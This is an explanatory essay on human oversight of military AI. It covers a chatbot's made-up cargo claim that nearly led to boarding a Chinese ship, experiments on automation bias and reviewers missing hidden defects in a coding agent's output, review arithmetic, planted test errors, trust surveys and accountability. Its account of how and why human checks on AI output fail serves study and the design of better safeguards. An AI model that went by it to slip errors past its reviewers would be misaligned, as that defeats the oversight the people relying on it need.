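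Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who did not question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of its sources. Keating calls the case a textbook example of automation bias. That seems fair for the analyst, who accepted the chatbot's answer. It fits the later readers less well, because they apparently did not know that a machine had produced the claim and were trusting a colleague's report, as officers routinely have to do.

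### How the error came to light

Accounts differ slightly on who discovered the problem. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's article as saying that officials "dug deeper into the report" just before the operation. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst with the discovery. This looks like a misreading, since in CNN's wording the analyst wrote the report and other officials found the problem.

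None of the accounts explains why those officials looked again. They may have followed a standard procedure for boarding a foreign ship, or one person may have had a doubt. If a procedure caught the error, it should catch the next one too, but a chance doubt may not recur.

The Pentagon has offered no public explanation. Israel National News reports that neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to CNN, while Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) says both declined to comment. It is therefore unclear whether analysts must now disclose their use of chatbots, or whether anyone has withdrawn other reports written the same way. One of CNN's sources said that similar AI "hallucinations", meaning confident statements with no basis in fact, had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community.

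Shortly before the incident, in January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released a strategy to give the department's three million military and civilian personnel access to leading AI models, and he promised to "unleash experimentation". According to The Jerusalem Post, officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different orders and safety standards. AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026), published in May, mentions Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of Special Operations Command, in its account of such warnings by senior officers.

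One of CNN's sources, who knows current military policy, said there was "no real guidance" on how having a human in the loop would prevent civilian casualties or friendly fire. In the ship case, for example, a rule that a person must approve every boarding would have changed nothing, because people wrote, distributed and acted on the report.

### Checks that could have come earlier

A recent image of the site would have been the most useful check for Minab. Planners could have required an image newer than a set age for every fixed target and rejected any entry without one. This takes little time when the target is a building and the attacker chooses the day of the attack. A list of places that forces may not strike could also have helped, but only if someone had added the school to it, and whoever failed to update the target data might have failed to do that too. A rule connecting the list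 to the target data would have been better still, so that when an analyst notes that a building is a school, the target entry becomes invalid until someone resolves the contradiction.

A date limit would not have prevented the error about the ship, because the intelligence was apparently recent. The chatbot misread it, so someone needed to compare the chatbot's conclusion with the manifest before the report went out. The analyst could have done this, but people are poor at finding faults in work they have just finished. A second analyst who saw the manifest and the intercepts but not the conclusion would have been a stronger check. An expert on nuclear materials might have settled the matter quickly by asking what else the listed goods are used for.

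Asking another chatbot would have taken less effort but been less reliable. If the government's tools are copies of a few commercial models, two of them may misread the same line in the same way, much as two Patriot batteries reported the same false missile.

The easiest measure is a label stating that AI helped write the report. Every later reader would then have known where to look, although the label would not have corrected the claim about the cargo. Labels will become less useful as AI use spreads, because readers soon stop noticing a warning that appears on every report. Linking each claim to the document behind it would stay useful for longer, since a reader could open the manifest and see whether it supports the claim.

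These checks also need people. The Minab review reportedly listed staffing cuts among the causes, and having a second analyst check every report requires either more analysts or fewer reports. Commanders may reasonably accept less checking when a false claim would lead only to another satellite photograph. When it could send armed personnel onto a foreign ship or put a school on a target list, it is hard to justify less checking to save an hour's work.

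### Why the late check worked for the ship

Officials stopped the boarding at the last moment, so a late human check can work even when the error began much earlier. They had several advantages over anyone who might have reviewed the Minab target. A cargo ship at 15 knots covers about 28 kilometres in an hour, so they could delay briefly without losing it. They had one ship and one report to check, and the report was still available to examine. The ship was also Chinese, and the risk of war between nuclear powers gave everyone involved a reason to be sure.

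The school was one of roughly 1,000 targets that day, and nothing suggests that its entry would have stood out even to a conscientious approving officer. Scrutiny late in the process tends to go to decisions that already worry people, so it can miss an outdated entry that raises no concern. This is a reason to set the same minimum check for every target rather than rely on officers to sense which ones deserve a closer look.

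As with Petrov's refusal in 1983, one success is poor evidence of how often late checks succeed. If ten false reports a year led to planned operations and officials caught 80% of them just beforehand, two operations would still go ahead on false grounds. Nobody outside the government knows the real figures, and this case became public only because people spoke to CNN. Military aviators have long reported near misses so that others can learn from them. A similar duty to report AI errors caught in time would show which checks catch them and at what stage.

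Even if officials had missed the error, the boarding party could still have found it by opening the containers. The sailors might have had to fight first, but the operation allowed them to inspect the evidence before anyone destroyed anything. The Tomahawk strike on Minab included no such inspection. For a strike of that kind, someone has to check the site before launch, when a mistake wastes only a photograph.

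## Experiments on whether people catch machine errors

Armed forces seldom publish how many wrong targets their reviewers reject, so most of the evidence on human checking comes from experiments. Because researchers plant the errors themselves, they can count how many the participants catch. In many of these experiments, participants missed a large share of the errors, although two recent studies of military participants found more reluctance to rely on AI than uncritical trust in it.

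### Student pilots with a fallible aid

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment on 80 students in a simple flight simulator. Skitka explains in *Automation*, a report for NASA, that each student kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half the students also had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

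Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students who had only the instruments missed 3%, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The aided students also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, although their instruments contradicted the aid. Researchers call missing an unannounced event an error of omission and following a wrong instruction an error of commission.

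The aid still improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. That makes the aid worth using if all mistakes are equally serious, but not if the few it adds include shooting down a friendly aircraft.

The students guessed that the aid was right about 81% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, and followed it anyway. Aviation Today reported that virtually all the airline pilots tested in a more realistic simulator shut down an engine after a false fire warning, then said in a questionnaire that such a warning was not enough by itself to diagnose a fire. Operators' accounts of how carefully they check are therefore weak evidence. This also applies to *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, in which no participant mentioned blindly following the machine.

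### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. An "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" then gave advice, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

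How often people switched their answers after AI advice depended on their knowledge and experience of AI. The estimated rate was 20% for those with the least, rose to 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do, while people who know more also understand its limits.

Some people switched from a wrong answer to a right one, so a switch is not necessarily a mistake. The average participant got only 2.65 of five practice aircraft right, little better than tossing a coin, and someone who is guessing has no strong reason to stick with a first answer. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that were correct rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased, which is better evidence for the value of experience.

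### Cadets and serving personnel

In 2025 the same researchers and a colleague gave the task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI gave wrong advice on the easier aircraft, an estimated 8% of cadets' answers and 18% of civilians' answers switched to the wrong one, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively as when it was still in testing, while civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

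Military education may explain the difference, but the experiment cannot prove it because the groups also differed in other ways. The cadets had chosen a military career and volunteered for the study for a small course bonus. The civilians came from nine countries and took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would be a serious problem, but the figure is probably too high. The cadets' 516 trials are about the number expected if the researchers counted every easier aircraft with AI advice, including those where the advice matched the cadet's first answer. In that case, a cadet who answered correctly at first and kept that answer would count as rejecting correct advice. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first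 answer.

A larger military study also found aversion to AI. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross, used a close replica of targeting software in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, says the team found no evidence of automation bias, but warns that one study has clear limits.

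### Where other experiments disagree

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), people identified enemy fighters and civilians in briefly shown images and decided whether to kill. A robot then disagreed at random. People often abandoned correct identifications, and their accuracy fell by about 20%. They were less willing to change their answer when they had first judged the target a civilian.

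Experts also follow bad advice. In a study by Dratsch and others, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the product a good reputation, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy dropped from 80% to 20%. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians made similar errors with a real, state-of-the-art language model.

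People who check the work of AI agents also often miss errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to oversee a coding agent whose code sometimes had a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned that those checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five.

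These results conflict less with the Israeli study than they seem to, because that study compared trust in two sources, while the others measured whether people recognised wrong advice. An officer can distrust AI and still be unable to tell its good recommendations from its bad ones. Suppose an officer approves 80% of the strikes that human analysts propose and 60% of those that software proposes, whether or not the target is right. The comparison would show a strong aversion to AI, but the officer would approve wrong AI targets at the same rate as right ones.

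Participants in an experiment also work in different circumstances from military personnel, with no superiors shouting at them and no shortage of targets. Procedures can also direct personnel to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, as Kahn and colleagues point out and as Abraham's sources said of Lavender, and a test of individual judgment will not detect that.

### Rare errors, short checks and shared evidence

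*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises decades of vigilance research showing that people become less likely to detect a signal as signals become rarer and the watch gets longer. Reliable machines make this worse. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A Patriot crew that has seen thousands of correct symbols is in a similar position to people using the consistently accurate aid.

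Better software can still be worth having, even if reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. If 10% of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and reviewers catch half, 50 errors remain. If 1% are wrong and bored reviewers catch a fifth, 8 remain. But nearly all of that improvement comes from the software, and a force would be wrong to expect its reviewers to keep catching half. Experiments may also overstate how well reviewers catch errors in practice, because errors are so common in them. The advice in the aircraft task was wrong about half the time, far more often than the advice of any system a force would keep using.

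People under time pressure spend less time checking a machine's output. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went into repairs. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch their answers after AI advice. Those rounds both allowed less time and hid more of the aircraft, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

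Extra time helps reviewers little if they have nothing to compare the answer with. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse-gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports, with the original table on screen. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, which they could find by comparing two numbers. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for which emissions counted, even though those rules were also on screen.

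In the hardest rounds of the aircraft experiments, one of the three identifying features was completely hidden. Kahn and colleagues left these rounds out of their analysis of automation bias because nobody could have verified the answer. An officer who sees a target's score but none of the intelligence behind it is in the same position for every target.

### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and a reviewer catches half of the wrong ones. That is a better rate than participants achieved with the coding agent. Fifty wrong recommendations get through. If a second reviewer also catches half, and misses different things from the first, the number left is

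100 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 25

The second 0.5 is doubtful. It should be the chance that the second reviewer misses an error *given that the first one missed it*. If both look at the same summary on the same screen, the second will tend to miss the same errors as the first. If the second reviewer misses 90% of the 50 errors the first one missed, 45 remain, and if their judgments are identical, all 50 do.

Skitka tested whether a second person watching the instruments reduces errors, using 144 students who worked alone or in pairs. The pairs did not make measurably fewer errors of either kind. The co-pilots had to solve arithmetic problems at the same time, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Each member of a pair may also have relied on the other to look. Beck and colleagues note that when several reviewers see the same machine suggestion, their agreement can make the results look more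 accurate than they are.

Reviewers also reject correct recommendations. Suppose each reviewer rejects 10% of the correct recommendations they see, and the second reviewer sees only those the first approved. At 20 seconds per recommendation, the time one Israeli officer said he spent on each Lavender target, the results are as follows.

| Arrangement | Wrong recommendations approved | Sound recommendations rejected | Total checking time |
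|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 0 | None |
| One reviewer | 50 | 90 | 5.6 hours |
| Two reviewers with independent evidence | 25 | 171 | 10.3 hours |
| Two reviewers who judge identically | 50 | 90 | 10.3 hours |

In this example, a single reviewer rejects 140 recommendations, 90 of which are sound. Sending the rejected items to an analyst for a fuller look would be better than telling the reviewer to approve more, which would let more unsound recommendations through. A commander who saw only that most rejections were mistaken might do the latter. At ten minutes each, the analyst would need about 23 hours for all 140 items, which is feasible for fixed targets chosen before a war but impossible during a missile attack.

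Rejecting a correct machine recommendation does the most harm in air defence, where a missed missile can kill within a minute. A force can therefore accept suspicious reviewers for planned strikes, but it needs better evidence before making air-defence crews equally suspicious.

The table also does not account for reviewers becoming less alert as the hours pass. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* reports an experiment on detecting undersea threats in which tired participants became more confident in their false alarms. Software that pointed out possible targets did not improve participants' detection, even when they were alert.

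### Training and warnings

Skitka's second experiment also compared three kinds of training. Some students were told that they *could* check the aid against the instruments, others that they *must*, and a third group learned about automation bias, including the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. Students told they could check followed an average of 3.84 of six wrong instructions, while those taught about the bias followed 2.59. Telling students they must check produced no reliable improvement, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside every instruction on the screen. None of the training reduced errors of omission, perhaps because people have no reason to be suspicious when the aid is silent.

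A warning may take time to work. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, people sorted patterns of light and dark cells, and an AI gave wrong advice on one type of pattern. In the first phase, people warned about AI errors misclassified 32% of these patterns, hardly fewer than the 35% for people who got the advice without a warning. People who worked without AI misclassified 4%. In the second phase, the warned group's rate fell to 15% and the unwarned group's to 24%, but people without AI still did much better.

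Knowledge of the task may matter more for catching errors than familiarity with AI. Advanced programmers caught 57% of the coding agent's hidden defects and beginners caught 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The sample included only seven advanced programmers and six beginners, but the radiologists' results are consistent with this pattern. These findings are a reason for armed forces to train reviewers in intelligence analysis and aircraft recognition as well as in operating the software.

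Pressure to do well has been less useful. Beck and colleagues offered half their participants a chance of a bonus for accuracy. This had no meaningful effect, although the bonus was under one pound and went only to the top tenth. BrainFacts's *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes hiring research in which reminding people that they were responsible for the final decision did not help either. This casts some doubt on rules that expect people to take care because they have been named as accountable.

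Beck and colleagues found that people sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who viewed it favourably. The sceptics also rejected more correct suggestions, but were more accurate overall. A force could consider attitudes to AI when choosing reviewers, provided it monitors both missed errors and wrongly rejected suggestions.

### Showing uncertainty and reasons

If software marks the recommendations it is least sure of, reviewers can spend more time on those. Suppose it flags 200 of the 1,000 recommendations, including 80 of the 100 wrong ones. A reviewer could give each flagged item 100 seconds and still finish in 5.6 hours. But if the software's confidence scores are the same for wrong recommendations as for right ones, the 200 flagged items will include only about 20 of the errors. The other 80 will go unchecked, which is worse than giving every recommendation 20 seconds.

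The aircraft experiments told participants how much testing the adviser had undergone, which is a cruder signal than a probability attached to each answer. Among the general public, the "extensive testing" label raised switching after AI advice by less than two percentage points. Cadets reacted more strongly. Because neither experiment supplied a probability for each answer, they provide little evidence about whether officers would use one well.

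Explanations have a similar weakness. In *Black Box Warfare*, extra detail made participants as willing to approve a strike based on the software's information as one based on a human officer's. That is an improvement if the software is right, but if it is wrong, a persuasive explanation could win over someone who would have refused. BrainFacts reports that showing hiring staff separate ratings on several factors worked better than showing one overall score, which suggests that detail helps most when people can check its parts. For a target, that would mean showing the photograph and its date, not just a sentence saying the site is military.

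### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

A reviewer who writes down a judgment before seeing the machine's has something to compare it with. Participants in both aircraft experiments did this, and the civilians in the matched sample then followed wrong advice 18% of the time, compared with 65% for Skitka's students. The experiments cannot show whether the first judgment caused any of this gap, because the tasks were quite different and neither aircraft experiment included a group that saw the AI's answer straight away.

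Holbrook and colleagues' participants also decided first, but a judgment made from a glimpse is easy to abandon, and many gave way when the robot disagreed. The method probably works best when the reviewer has good evidence and the procedure requires a stop whenever reviewer and machine disagree, so that nobody can settle the matter by clicking on the machine's answer. It is also slow, because the reviewer does much of the work that the software was supposed to save. A force could require it for a random sample of targets and for every target where many civilians are at risk.

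### Planting test errors

Airport security services insert images of fake weapons into their X-ray machines to keep screeners alert, and a military force could similarly plant errors in target lists. The coding experiment gives some idea of how long the effect might last. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a failure exposed by the automatic checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct piece of work came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks differed in difficulty, though the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. If alertness does fade after a single correct result, occasional test errors will not maintain it.

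Feedback may do more to help people catch errors. Participants caught 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their code had actually performed, though their confidence barely changed. Everyone received this feedback, so practice alone could account for some of the gain. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, starting with three wrong suggestions instead of three right ones made no difference to later performance. Those participants apparently never learned which suggestions had been wrong, so test errors may teach people nothing unless someone explains them afterwards.

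Planted errors are more clearly useful for measurement. If a reviewer catches 60 of 100, the true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%, since the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.096

At 20 seconds each, that takes 33 minutes of the reviewer's time. Commanders would then know roughly how much protection the check provides, at least against errors like the planted ones. Adding known good targets would show how many the reviewer wrongly rejects. The planted errors must resemble real mistakes, such as a school recorded as a barracks, not obvious ones. A technical block must also stop them from reaching a weapon, because these experiments suggest that reviewers will approve some of them.

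## Whose trust a human check earns

A force can plant errors in its own target lists to learn how much protection its human checks provide. Few people outside the force will see the results, so most have to judge a military AI system by what officials say about it. Officials often say that a human makes the final decision, and at least six groups have a stake in whether that assurance is good enough.

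| Group | What they need to believe | What they can infer from a human check |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | The system works in the conditions at hand and will not attack their own side | They can step in, if they have the time and information |
| Commanders | The system will carry out their intent | Somebody can enforce their orders, though not how reliably |
| Allies | The system will not hit their forces or involve them in unlawful attacks | Another country's officer can stop a strike, under that country's rules |
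| The public at home | Their armed forces attack only lawful targets, and somebody answers for mistakes | A person made the decision |
| Adversaries | An attack is a decision and not a malfunction | Very little, because they cannot verify the check |
| Civilians in the war zone | Nobody will mistake them for a target | Almost nothing, because they cannot see who checks or how |

### Being trusted and deserving trust

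People fall back on trust when a machine is too complex to understand fully. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on why people rely on machines, calls excessive reliance "misuse", as when the Patriot crews believed a false missile symbol. It calls rejecting useful automation "disuse", as when a pilot switches off a working collision-avoidance system.

Calibrated trust avoids both, but it has to follow a system's reliability from one set of conditions to another. Suppose target-recognition software is right 95% of the time in open desert and 70% of the time in towns, and a force uses it in the desert four times out of five. Its overall accuracy is

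0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%

An officer who knows only the overall figure will trust the software slightly too little in the desert and far too much in a town.

Whether a system deserves trust depends on how it performs, whereas surveys about hypothetical weapons measure only how people feel about it.

### What American officers and cadets trust

In October 2023 Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer who teaches at the Army War College, surveyed senior officers studying there and at the Naval War College. He reports the results in *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026). Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology in a war against a major power. Lushenko randomly varied nine features, including the technology's precision, the degree of human control and the number of civilian deaths. The officers then rated their trust, and he converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

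Average trust was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Officers also trusted manually operated AI less than AI under shared control, so more human involvement did not always mean more trust.

Other features mattered as much or more:

| Change in the description | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| Full autonomy instead of shared control | −0.09 |
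| Highest precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Highest civilian death toll instead of two deaths at most | −0.31 |

The size of the last effect partly reflects how extreme the scenarios were. One officer's comments mention systems that kill a thousand or more civilians. These officers still did not treat human control as a substitute for good results. One wrote that for strike systems with no human to hold accountable, "I want to see precision above 95 percent".

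The sample was small. According to *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko's earlier Modern War Institute essay, it consisted of nearly 100 officers and does not represent the armed forces as a whole. Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, but the descriptions covered features such as air or ground platforms and strikes, so the results may be better evidence about weapons. He also cites research by Miron and colleagues that found largely similar concerns among senior British officers.

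In November 2023 Lushenko extended the experiment to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains American students to become officers. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, especially when these contributed most to the mission. This willingness could lead to misuse, though it may only mean that the cadets gave the mission more weight. The West Point cadets in the aircraft-identification experiment, by contrast, relied much more on an adviser that had been extensively tested.

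Officers may also support weapons they do not trust. Lushenko's (2023) *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, another experiment at the two war colleges, compared four uses of AI with a baseline group whose scenario did not specify the level of decision or the type of oversight. Trust in AI that made strategic decisions was 18.8% below the baseline under machine oversight and 10.5% below it under human oversight. Human oversight recovered a little under half of the lost trust, although the 10.5% drop was not significant in all of his tests.

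Officers supported battlefield AI under machine oversight significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko suggests that officers may feel obliged to accept forms of warfare against their own preferences. If so, a military cannot count on distrustful officers to keep an unreliable weapon out of use.

### Why the public prefers a human operator

The broadest recent evidence on public opinion comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. These ranged from satellite image analysis to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

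The autonomous defence system was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating fell below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in Britain, where it was 3.89. About 95% of the variation in overall support was between people within the same country.

General views of AI were the best predictor of support. With other factors held constant, each extra point on a seven-point scale of AI's perceived benefits was associated with 0.45 points more support across the six uses. Moral objection to machines making life-and-death decisions had almost no association with overall support, though it was linked to lower support for the autonomous system. A campaign against that weapon may therefore do little to turn people against software like Maven or Lavender.

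This survey cannot isolate the effect of a human check, because the six uses involved different tasks as well as different degrees of control. The use closest to Lavender was AI identifying potential targets for future air strikes. Its description did not include how long anyone would spend checking the targets, so people who found it acceptable were not endorsing a 20-second check.

*Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2023) better isolates the effect of the human operator. In June 2022, 999 Americans read about a UN-mandated operation against insurgents in Nigeria. They chose whether the commander should send a drone whose human pilot selects the target or one whose software does. When the description gave no error rates, only 7% chose the autonomous drone.

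The researchers told other participants how often each drone mistook civilians for insurgents. The odds of choosing the autonomous drone roughly doubled when the risks were equal. They then rose about tenfold when the autonomous drone was slightly safer. If these ratios are combined, the odds in the last case are

(0.07 / 0.93) × 2.0 × 10.2 = 1.5

That corresponds to about 60% of people choosing the autonomous drone. Making it much safer still produced no significant further increase.

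Much of the preference for a human pilot therefore seems to rest on a belief that people make fewer mistakes. When the researchers asked another 300 Americans to guess the risk of misidentification, they guessed, on average, 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. But people who thought the risks were about equal still tended to prefer the pilot, so expected accuracy is not the only reason.

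People in other countries seem to respond to risk similarly. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, in which information about targeting risks had similar effects in all four countries. Support for autonomous weapons was higher in China than in the others. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

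Respondents are more hostile when the question gives no such information. In 2018, Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* found 61% opposed to autonomous weapons and 22% in favour. Israelis were evenly divided, with 41% on each side, and half of Indian respondents were in favour.

By contrast, *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) found in three American experiments with a representative sample that the degree of autonomy had little effect on trust in a system's reliability. Participants in *Algorithmic Aversion?* compared two drones side by side, which may have made them think harder about the difference between them. Either way, officials who want public support for a human operator would be unwise to base their case only on accuracy, because software may become more accurate than the operator.

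### Allies, adversaries and people under attack

None of these surveys asked people living under bombardment whether a human check made them trust the attacker more. Jungherr and colleagues left out countries in active conflict zones, including Ukraine. A survey there would be difficult and possibly dangerous. The question might also seem absurd to someone whose house had just been hit, since the Israeli officers said a person had approved every Lavender target.

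Civilians may find a warning, a safe route out, or an honest investigation afterwards more useful than human approval of a strike. That approval might even make a wrongful strike harder to forgive, because someone chose to carry it out.

There is also little evidence about allies' trust. In Lushenko's experiment, trust did not depend on whether allies or rivals had adopted the same technology, but he did not ask allied officers whether they would trust an American system. For the Tornado's crew in 2003, knowing that people controlled the nearby battery would have been less useful than knowing that it had not loaded one of the coalition's identification codes.

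Adversaries have particular reason to doubt assurances of human control, because they cannot see whether a weapon is in automatic mode. A human check can also make an accident look deliberate. If American forces had boarded the Chinese ship in 2026, Beijing would have had little reason to believe that officers had ordered the operation because of a chatbot's mistake.

In nuclear deterrence, a government may see an advantage in removing the human check, because an enemy is more likely to believe a threat of retaliation that nobody can call off. But that credibility is a poor kind of trust to seek, because removing the check also makes a false alarm far more dangerous.

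### When reassurance increases harm

A weak check can reduce the risk of each strike and still lead to more wrongful strikes overall, if it persuades commanders to use the system more. Suppose a force carries out 100 strikes a month on software's recommendations, and 10 of them hit the wrong target. It adds a reviewer who catches a fifth of the errors. Reassured, commanders triple the number of recommendations they send for review. The number of wrongful strikes is now

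300 × 0.10 × (1 − 0.2) = 24

Officials can truthfully say that the reviewer made each strike less likely to be wrong, but wrongful strikes have more than doubled.

More generally, if use grows by a factor of r and reviewers catch a share c of the errors, wrongful strikes fall only when

r × (1 − c) < 1, which means c > 1 − 1/r

If use triples after a human check is added, reviewers must catch more than two-thirds of the errors for fewer to get through than before. Participants who checked the coding agent caught 39% of its hidden defects. At that rate, use could grow by only 64% before more errors got through than before the check was added.

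The extra strikes may replace something worse, such as shelling a whole neighbourhood. Total harm could then fall even though the software's errors increase. A fair comparison therefore has to include what the force would have done without the system.

None of these trust surveys measured whether adding a human check leads commanders to use a system more. But a check could have that effect by making a system easier to approve, because risk ratings under Britain's JSP 936 are based on the assumption that safeguards such as an operator's veto will work.

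### Who takes the blame

Besides catching errors, a human check provides someone to hold accountable. Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, argues that a person who expects to bear the consequences has a reason to prevent mistakes, and that it is hard to think of an alternative until algorithms can be punished.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, objects that blame may fall on a person who had little control over what the machine did. The name comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, explains that a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator. An army can blame the officer who approved a wrong target and keep the software, time limit and training that made the mistake likely.

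The Patriot officer whom an Army board wanted to reprimand for not aborting an interceptor fits this description fairly well, if Hawley is right that the crew acted as trained. But Elish's objection does not excuse operators in general, because it doesn't cover an officer who approves a wrong target despite ample time and good evidence.

Public opinion may add to the problem. Zwald and colleagues found that the more autonomous a drone was, the less Americans blamed its operator for civilian deaths. This makes sense if people correctly judge the operator's control. But if a check looks thorough from outside, people may assume the operator had real control and assign blame accordingly, even if the operator saw only a name and a score.

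The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices* describes a worry that soldiers who can blame their software will take less care, and that their moral judgment will weaken from disuse. Operators therefore need to remain responsible for what they can control.

Defenders of command responsibility reply that the operator need not bear all the blame. *Algorithmic Aversion?* summarises their argument that the law can hold commanders and programmers responsible if they disregarded the law of war or failed to do what was necessary to prevent harm. Armies already share responsibility this way, since senior officers set the limits within which soldiers act. If the account of Lavender is accurate, the commanders who decided that a male voice was enough of a check bear more responsibility for the check's predictable errors than an officer who followed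 their instructions.

Investigators need records to show this. A log that contains only the approving officer's name and the time of approval would make the crumple zone worse. It should also show what was on the screen, how long the officer had to decide, what the officer was allowed to reject, and who set the threshold and the required number of targets. The same file should include senior officers' decisions to accept known error rates. Without those decisions, investigators may find that the last person made a mistake without asking who made that mistake likely.

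Good records don't ensure that anyone will act on them. The force that keeps the logs often investigates itself, and commanders may claim that their staff or a contractor misled them. Naming responsible officers may not increase public support either. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, telling participants that accountable officers were in the chain of command did not significantly raise support for the autonomous drone. Most people in a follow-up survey thought it was harder to assign responsibility for an autonomous drone's mistakes, but this belief did not predict which drone they preferred. Accountability still matters because victims are owed it, even if it does little to raise public support.

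### Evidence that could justify trust

*Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, a 2024 book edited by Schraagen, argues that trust requires sound development and testing throughout a system's life, and explanations that developers and certifying authorities can examine. Outsiders also need some of that evidence, because without it they have to rely on the authorities' judgment.

Published tests would be a good start if they covered the person and the software together, because an accuracy figure for the software alone would not show what the human check adds. A ministry could report how many planted errors reviewers caught, how many good recommendations they rejected, how much time they were allowed, and the general conditions of the test.

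Logs could then show whether reviewers work as carefully in operations as they did in the test. If reviewers took three minutes per target in the test but 20 seconds in operations, the test result no longer applies. A low refusal rate is harder to interpret, because it can mean that the software makes few mistakes or that reviewers approve everything.

Incident reports would be more useful if they included the number of strikes investigators had examined, including those that nobody had complained about. Five wrongful strikes out of 5,000 would suggest a much safer system than five out of 50, provided investigators had looked equally hard for errors in both cases. A rise in reported incidents can also be good news if crews have started to admit near misses.

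Outside inspectors could check that a force has not left out its worst results. Officers might welcome them. In Lushenko's experiment, international regulation raised trust about as much as full autonomy lowered it, and national regulation raised it almost as much. But he did not specify what the regulators would do, so the result does not show that officers would accept an inspector reading their logs.

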